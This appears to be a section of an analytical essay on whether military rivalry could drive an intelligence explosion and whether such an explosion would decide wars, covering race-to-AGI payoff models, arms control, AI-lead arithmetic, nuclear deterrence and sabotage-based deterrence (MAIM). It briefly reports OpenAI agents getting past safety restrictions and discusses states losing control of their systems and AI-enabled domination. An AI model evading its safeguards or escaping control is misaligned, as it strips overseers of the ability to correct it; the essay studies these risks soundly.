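Suppose a weapon reacts in ten milliseconds, and a new model every ten years is 50 per cent better than the last. After 40 years it is about five times as good. If engineers cut its reaction time to one millisecond and change nothing else, battles may become much harder for people to follow, but the rate of improvement stays the same. If they instead released a new model every year with the same gain each time, the weapon would be about 11 million times as good after 40 years. No real weapon could keep improving that fast, but the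 example shows why the time between models affects the rate of improvement so much more than reaction time does.

A new generation of weapons need not take years. Ukrainian drone makers change their designs within weeks, and the X-62A team rewrote large amounts of software in under a year. Weapons that depend mainly on software could therefore improve much faster than ships and aircraft have. In both cases, though, people had to decide what to change and check that it worked. Unless the weapon or its software takes over part of that work, faster updates only mean that people's improvements arrive sooner.

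### Rival forces as a feedback loop

One objection is that the loop runs between two armies, with each side's progress causing more progress on the other, so it is a mistake to look for it inside a single weapon. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with guided missiles. Navies saw they needed better defences, and Phalanx reached American ships thirteen years later. Designers elsewhere built missiles that flew faster or lower, which the next generation of defences had to counter.

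This is a real feedback loop, and it can continue for decades. But a better missile gives the other navy's engineers a new problem without helping them solve it. Suppose each side takes five years to answer the other, so that each fields a new weapon every ten years, and each new weapon is 20 per cent better than that side's last one. After fifty years, each side's weapons are about two and a half times as good, but the answers still take five years because the engineers work no faster. Frightened governments may speed up the work by hiring more engineers, but acceleration that comes from more money and people is not an intelligence explosion.

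The objection is stronger when the rivals are programs. The AlphaDogfight programs went through more rounds of competition during training than two air forces could in centuries. Attack and defence software could improve against each other in the same way. So rivalry can drive compounding improvement without people in every round. But the programs are still getting better at fighting, and they stop improving once they have learned everything they can from the simulator. To go further, they would have to improve how they learn, which is AI research.

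### A defence laboratory that automates AI research

A defence laboratory could pass all four tests. It would do so if its AI system designed a better one, and each new system did the same until the systems far surpassed human researchers. The claim that military computing is an intelligence explosion is therefore not false by definition.

The laboratory would be an instance because of its automated research, which a system can do without ever controlling a weapon. The laboratory's purpose would make no difference. The same computers, software and staff would pass the tests just as well if the government moved them to its health ministry, but the laboratory would fail if it spent its whole budget on faster missiles instead.

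Outsiders would find it hard to rule out a secret laboratory of this kind. METR needed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic to estimate how quickly one company was improving its models, and a defence ministry would be much less likely to let it in. But the public evidence suggests that civilian companies are ahead. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bates, 2017), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, found that the civilian sector led the technology. Eight years later, DARPA ran its cyber contest with the help of commercial models. An agency with far better systems might have wanted to hide them, but it would have had less need for the companies' help.

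### Revolutions in military affairs

Military writers used an older term, revolution in military affairs (RMA), for sudden, far-reaching changes in war. RSIS's *4IR* (2021), a commentary by the defence analyst Richard Bitzinger, describes an RMA as a discontinuous and disruptive change in how armed forces fight. An RMA requires new technology, new ideas about how to use it, and organisations willing to adapt.

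Bates distinguished an RMA from a larger military revolution, such as industrialisation or nuclear weapons, which changes society as a whole and forces armies to respond. Armed forces largely bring about an RMA themselves. Before the Second World War, Britain and France had access to much the same tanks, aircraft and radios as Germany, but Germany gained its advantage by combining them in a new way of attacking.

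Bates summarised the size of an RMA as "New Technology + Systems X Innovation X Adoption", where "systems" means how many kinds of equipment the technology can improve. He also argued that little happens without adoption, so the formula needs brackets round its first two terms. The total is then zero if an army refuses to adapt, however good the technology is.

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) resembles a singularity because the change is large and can happen suddenly, but nothing in the idea of an RMA implies that one makes the next arrive sooner. The armoured division, for example, made older ways of fighting obsolete without helping anyone to invent radar or the jet engine. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement must help to produce the next, though the growth could be smooth rather than sudden.

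In the 1990s, American planners expected information technology to bring a revolution in military affairs (RMA). Its supporters promised better information, networked forces and accurate long-range strikes. Bitzinger judges that the RMA fell short of these promises and that armies changed cautiously and gradually. Computers improved exponentially throughout this period, so very fast progress in a technology did not produce equally fast change in the forces that used it. Bitzinger thinks AI may finally bring the promised revolution, but that its effects will probably take decades.

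Bates concluded in 2017 that AI was not yet a revolution of either kind. AI built for particular tasks was new and could improve many weapons, but he found that armies had not developed the doctrine or made the organisational changes to exploit it. That judgement is now partly out of date, since Ukraine has reorganised much of its fighting around drones. He treated general AI as a separate case whose effects nobody could know. If armies adopt AI for particular tasks as thoroughly as they once adopted the tank, the result may be a revolution, but people will still have to design the weapons for the next one.

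## Whether military rivalry drives an explosion, and whether an explosion would decide wars

Armed forces could be connected to an intelligence explosion without producing one themselves. The cause claim is that rivalry between them might speed up an explosion, and the consequence claim is that an explosion might decide their wars.

### Vinge's case against bans

In 1993 Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, so a country that bans an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought safety rules built into the machines would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted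 one.

This is a good argument against one country banning automation by itself, but it is weaker against an agreement that binds every serious competitor, because nobody would be left to automate first. Vinge gave no examples of such agreements failing. His argument also doesn't depend on armies, because companies would still compete for customers if every country disbanded its armed forces. He could therefore be right about competition even if military rivalry added very little to it.

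### The race argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the modern form of this reasoning in order to reject it. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. The view that a state should race to build it rests on four premises:

1. People can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not can dominate them.
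3. Each state's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets it.
4. At least one rival is racing already or probably will.

If these premises are true, a government has a reason to race. For military rivalry to cause an intelligence explosion, the government must also act on that reason, and its actions must make research go faster than it would have under commercial competition alone.

Belief in the second premise seems to make people more willing to act. RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work on defence, ran exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. These recommendations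 are only weak evidence of what a government would do, because participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their choices.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show why two states might race even if both would be better off holding back. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and higher is better.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
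|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a separate study, RAND found that the United States and China could end up in one over AGI, but might cooperate if they decided the risks of hurrying outweighed the advantage of being first.

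Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because hurried development makes accidents, misuse and preventive war more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. With these revised payoffs, racing is still better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case for restraint therefore depends on a further argument that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

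They warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, but treating the payoffs as real quantities shows how much the best choice depends on the rival's response. Suppose the rival is 80 per cent likely to race if this state races, so that racing is worth 1.4 on average. If holding back lowers that likelihood to 30 per cent, holding back is worth 2.1 and is clearly better. If holding back lowers it only to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and the state should race.

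### Who pays for frontier AI

*The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, a commentary in the journal *Insight Turkey*, puts commercial research spending worldwide at about ten times military research spending. The gap in AI is probably much larger. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year. That is more than fifty times the roughly $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2026 for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

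The Pentagon does buy from the leading AI companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together come to at most about 0.1 per cent of $725 billion.

These figures are not quite comparable, because the companies' spending covers all their data centres and equipment, some of which have little to do with AI, while public budgets omit secret military programmes. China's military spending on AI is also largely unknown. But the gap is so large that it is very unlikely that military demand mainly funds frontier AI. That could change, because the Pentagon's whole budget is about a trillion dollars a year and a frightened government might move a large part of it to AI.

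States did not seem to be directing most of the work either, at least in mid-2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race to AGI had not begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to use. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which suggests that it knew of no such programme.

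Military-civil fusion, the usual term for the link between the two sectors, means that armed forces and companies develop technology together from the earliest stages of research. The United States, China and Israel have set up bodies to encourage it. The *Insight Turkey* commentary describes it mainly as a way for armed forces to use innovations from civilian industry. That would make military power depend on commercial AI, but would not by itself speed up commercial AI development.

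Rivalry can still speed up research without military money. OpenAI has told the US government that certain regulations, such as limits on using copyrighted material, would hurt the country in its race with China. If arguments like this persuade governments not to regulate, companies can go faster. Rivalry can also slow research down. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly for military reasons, and Chinese companies have had to work with fewer of them.

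### Rivals that restrained a weapon

Some military rivals have agreed to limit weapons that each could have built. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting defences against long-range missiles, and it lasted thirty years. Each side feared that strong defences would make the other build more missiles. Satellites could also detect the large radars that such defences needed, so cheating was difficult. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies were using them widely.

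The ban on biological weapons, also from 1972, supports Vinge's view, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Laboratories are much easier to hide than radars, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

AI is more like biology in this respect. In a paper in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely connected, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors could not check compliance with a treaty without seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and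 keep their access to markets. This might help to control weapons, but it would not slow the civilian research that could lead to an explosion.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in the United States goes further. It argues that treating AI as a type of weapon that inspectors can count is a mistake, and that China would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else while it caught up. This is a real difficulty for agreements about AI in general, but less so for an agreement about the largest training runs, which currently need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

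### Calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is Vinge's argument in practice, but the rivalry was commercial rather than military.

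In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only one of these measures that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Evaluators slow a company down little, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose its position. However, competition evidently does not always prevent a company from pausing alone. Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had got past safety restrictions, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

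Governments were more reluctant. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that the American president had promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It shows that companies will accept some oversight while they compete, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

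Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help prevent a war over a misunderstanding. It is also evidence that some cooperation on AI is possible between the two governments, though talking about accidents is much easier than agreeing to give up a lead.

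The claim that military rivalry drives an intelligence explosion is therefore plausible in a limited form. Rivalry gives governments a reason not to slow companies down, but commercial competition accounts for most of the money and speed.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

The strongest version of the claim that an explosion would decide wars uses Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". A military can overwhelm one opponent and still fall far short of that. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, but the same forces could not have dictated terms to the Soviet Union.

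A lead in AI would have to pass through several steps to bring domination:

1. One side gets much better AI than its rivals and keeps control of it.
2. The AI designs weapons or forms of attack that the rivals cannot counter.
3. The leading side builds and tests enough of these weapons before the rivals catch up.
4. It can use them, or threaten to, without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

Ord was writing about the start of this chain when he warned that self-improvement would widen the gap with a rival a few months behind. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. In one scenario, capability doubles every six months. In a second scenario, it doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six, three times in the six after that, and so on.

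| Month | Leader, steady growth | Follower, steady growth | Leader, accelerating growth | Follower, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 30 | 32 | 16 | 32,768 | 1,024 |

With steady growth, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. With accelerating growth, it is twice as capable after six months and 32 times as capable after thirty months, although the follower is still six months behind. If the leader then reaches a limit and stops, the follower reaches the same level six months later. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it before the follower catches up.

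Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough for domination. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels and suggest that domination might require something like level 30 against a rival at level 15. In the accelerating example, the leader's advantage grows by only one doubling every six months. If domination required a ten-doubling lead, the leader would need five years to build it, and by then its own capability would be 36 million billion times its starting level. Growth would almost certainly hit some limit before then. A faster explosion or a longer head start would make such a lead more likely.

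### Factories, fleets and bombs

An AI system might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but people would still have to build a million of them, test them and train others to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) describes a RAND report that advises American forces to use AI in ways that exploit mass, which requires factories, as well as deception, mission command (leaving decisions to junior commanders) and resistance to cyberattacks.

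RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through a country rather than a sprint to build one decisive system. If that is right, a country that reached AGI six months after a rival but adopted it better could end up stronger.

A state could copy a software weapon in seconds, without needing factories to produce it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as AI that is extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, however, that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. That record predates models that can break into a well-secured network on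 their own, so it is a less reliable guide to future attacks. But an army can still shoot without a working network, and defenders can also use AI to repair weaknesses.

Nuclear weapons make the last step much harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or defend perfectly against them. The attack would be enormously complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs.

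Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its enemy a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99 per cent for each submarine, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A government would have to be extremely confident, or reckless, to attack at those odds.

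This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI lead would bring domination, but it does not show that such a lead is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, including better tracking of submarines and less time for leaders to decide. A country that merely believes its weapons are at risk may put them on higher alert, which makes an accidental launch more likely. The lead might therefore cause a nuclear war that the leading side does not win.

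Fearon is more worried that AGI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons and undermine whole societies. In that case, an explosion would spread destructive power instead of concentrating it in the leading state.

A rival could also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can keep out the most capable state attackers. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three. If the follower in the accelerating example stole the leader's system after two years, it would immediately go from a sixteenth of the leader's capability to matching it, provided it had the chips and experts to run the system. The follower could instead train its own models on the outputs of the leader's public models and close part of the gap.

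The leading state might also lose control of its own system. An explosion fast enough to create a large lead would leave little time for safety work, and a state that cannot control its machines does not have a decisive advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to set off an intelligence explosion may try to prevent it. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one of them control over the rest. A state might secretly disrupt a rival's training run, openly launch a cyberattack on its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They argued that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from seeking such control, and called the resulting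 standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

If this worked, military rivalry would slow an explosion rather than drive it. The claim that an explosion would decide wars could still be true, because the scheme assumes that superintelligence would be worth fighting over.

Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI work without nuclear weapons. A government that expected nuclear retaliation might prefer to do nothing, and its rival would know that.

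AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Suppose each side watches ten data centres, and each centre has a 2 per cent chance per year of being mistaken for a superintelligence project. Each side then has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. Real projects could also escape notice, particularly if a software explosion took only a few months.

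*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the standoff is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A state might gain by hiding its project or striking early. Nuclear deterrence is easier to keep stable because each side can hide some of its weapons and still retaliate after an attack, while a data centre is large, fixed and hard to replace.

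Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic. They think such deterrence might gain time, but only for a while. Algorithms and chips will keep improving, so a dangerous project will eventually fit into a smaller building that is harder to find. If projects also become well defended against sabotage, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and that a policy can only make that temptation less dangerous. This is a fair reply to people who would ignore the problem, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would be stable.

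*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND paper, proposes instead making the country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep operating. During the Cold War, forces that could survive a first strike gave both sides less reason to launch one. The same reasoning suggests that states have less reason to race, or to bomb the leader, if they do not expect coming second to leave them helpless.

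### The singleton paradox

Zweibelson considers an extreme version of the claim that an intelligence explosion would decide wars, in which a superintelligent AI becomes a singleton. Bostrom uses this term for a single authority that makes all the most important decisions for a civilisation. The paradox is that such an AI might end war for good or start a catastrophic one. States could race to build the first singleton, and a state that had one might attack those still working on theirs.

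In an ordinary arms race people decide how to use the weapon, but in Zweibelson's version the winning state would hand those decisions to the machine. It might then never enjoy the power it had raced for, which is a serious problem for anyone racing for national advantage. But Zweibelson assumes that superintelligence brings total control, and he says little about how it would overcome obstacles such as factory production, hidden submarines or rival AI systems. In 2023 he also thought such a machine was at least decades away.

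### Causes and consequences are not instances

The American government paid for the first nuclear reactor, which started up in 1942, largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. Chain reactions then gave the United States a weapon that no other country had. Rivalry helped cause the project, and military power and victory over Japan followed, but only the process among the uranium atoms was a chain reaction.

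The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose fear of China led Congress to buy a civilian company ten times as many chips, and the explosion that followed produced a weapon that won a war. Military rivalry would have driven the explosion, and the explosion would have decided the war, even if the army's own drones and targeting computers had done nothing to improve AI and still failed the four tests.
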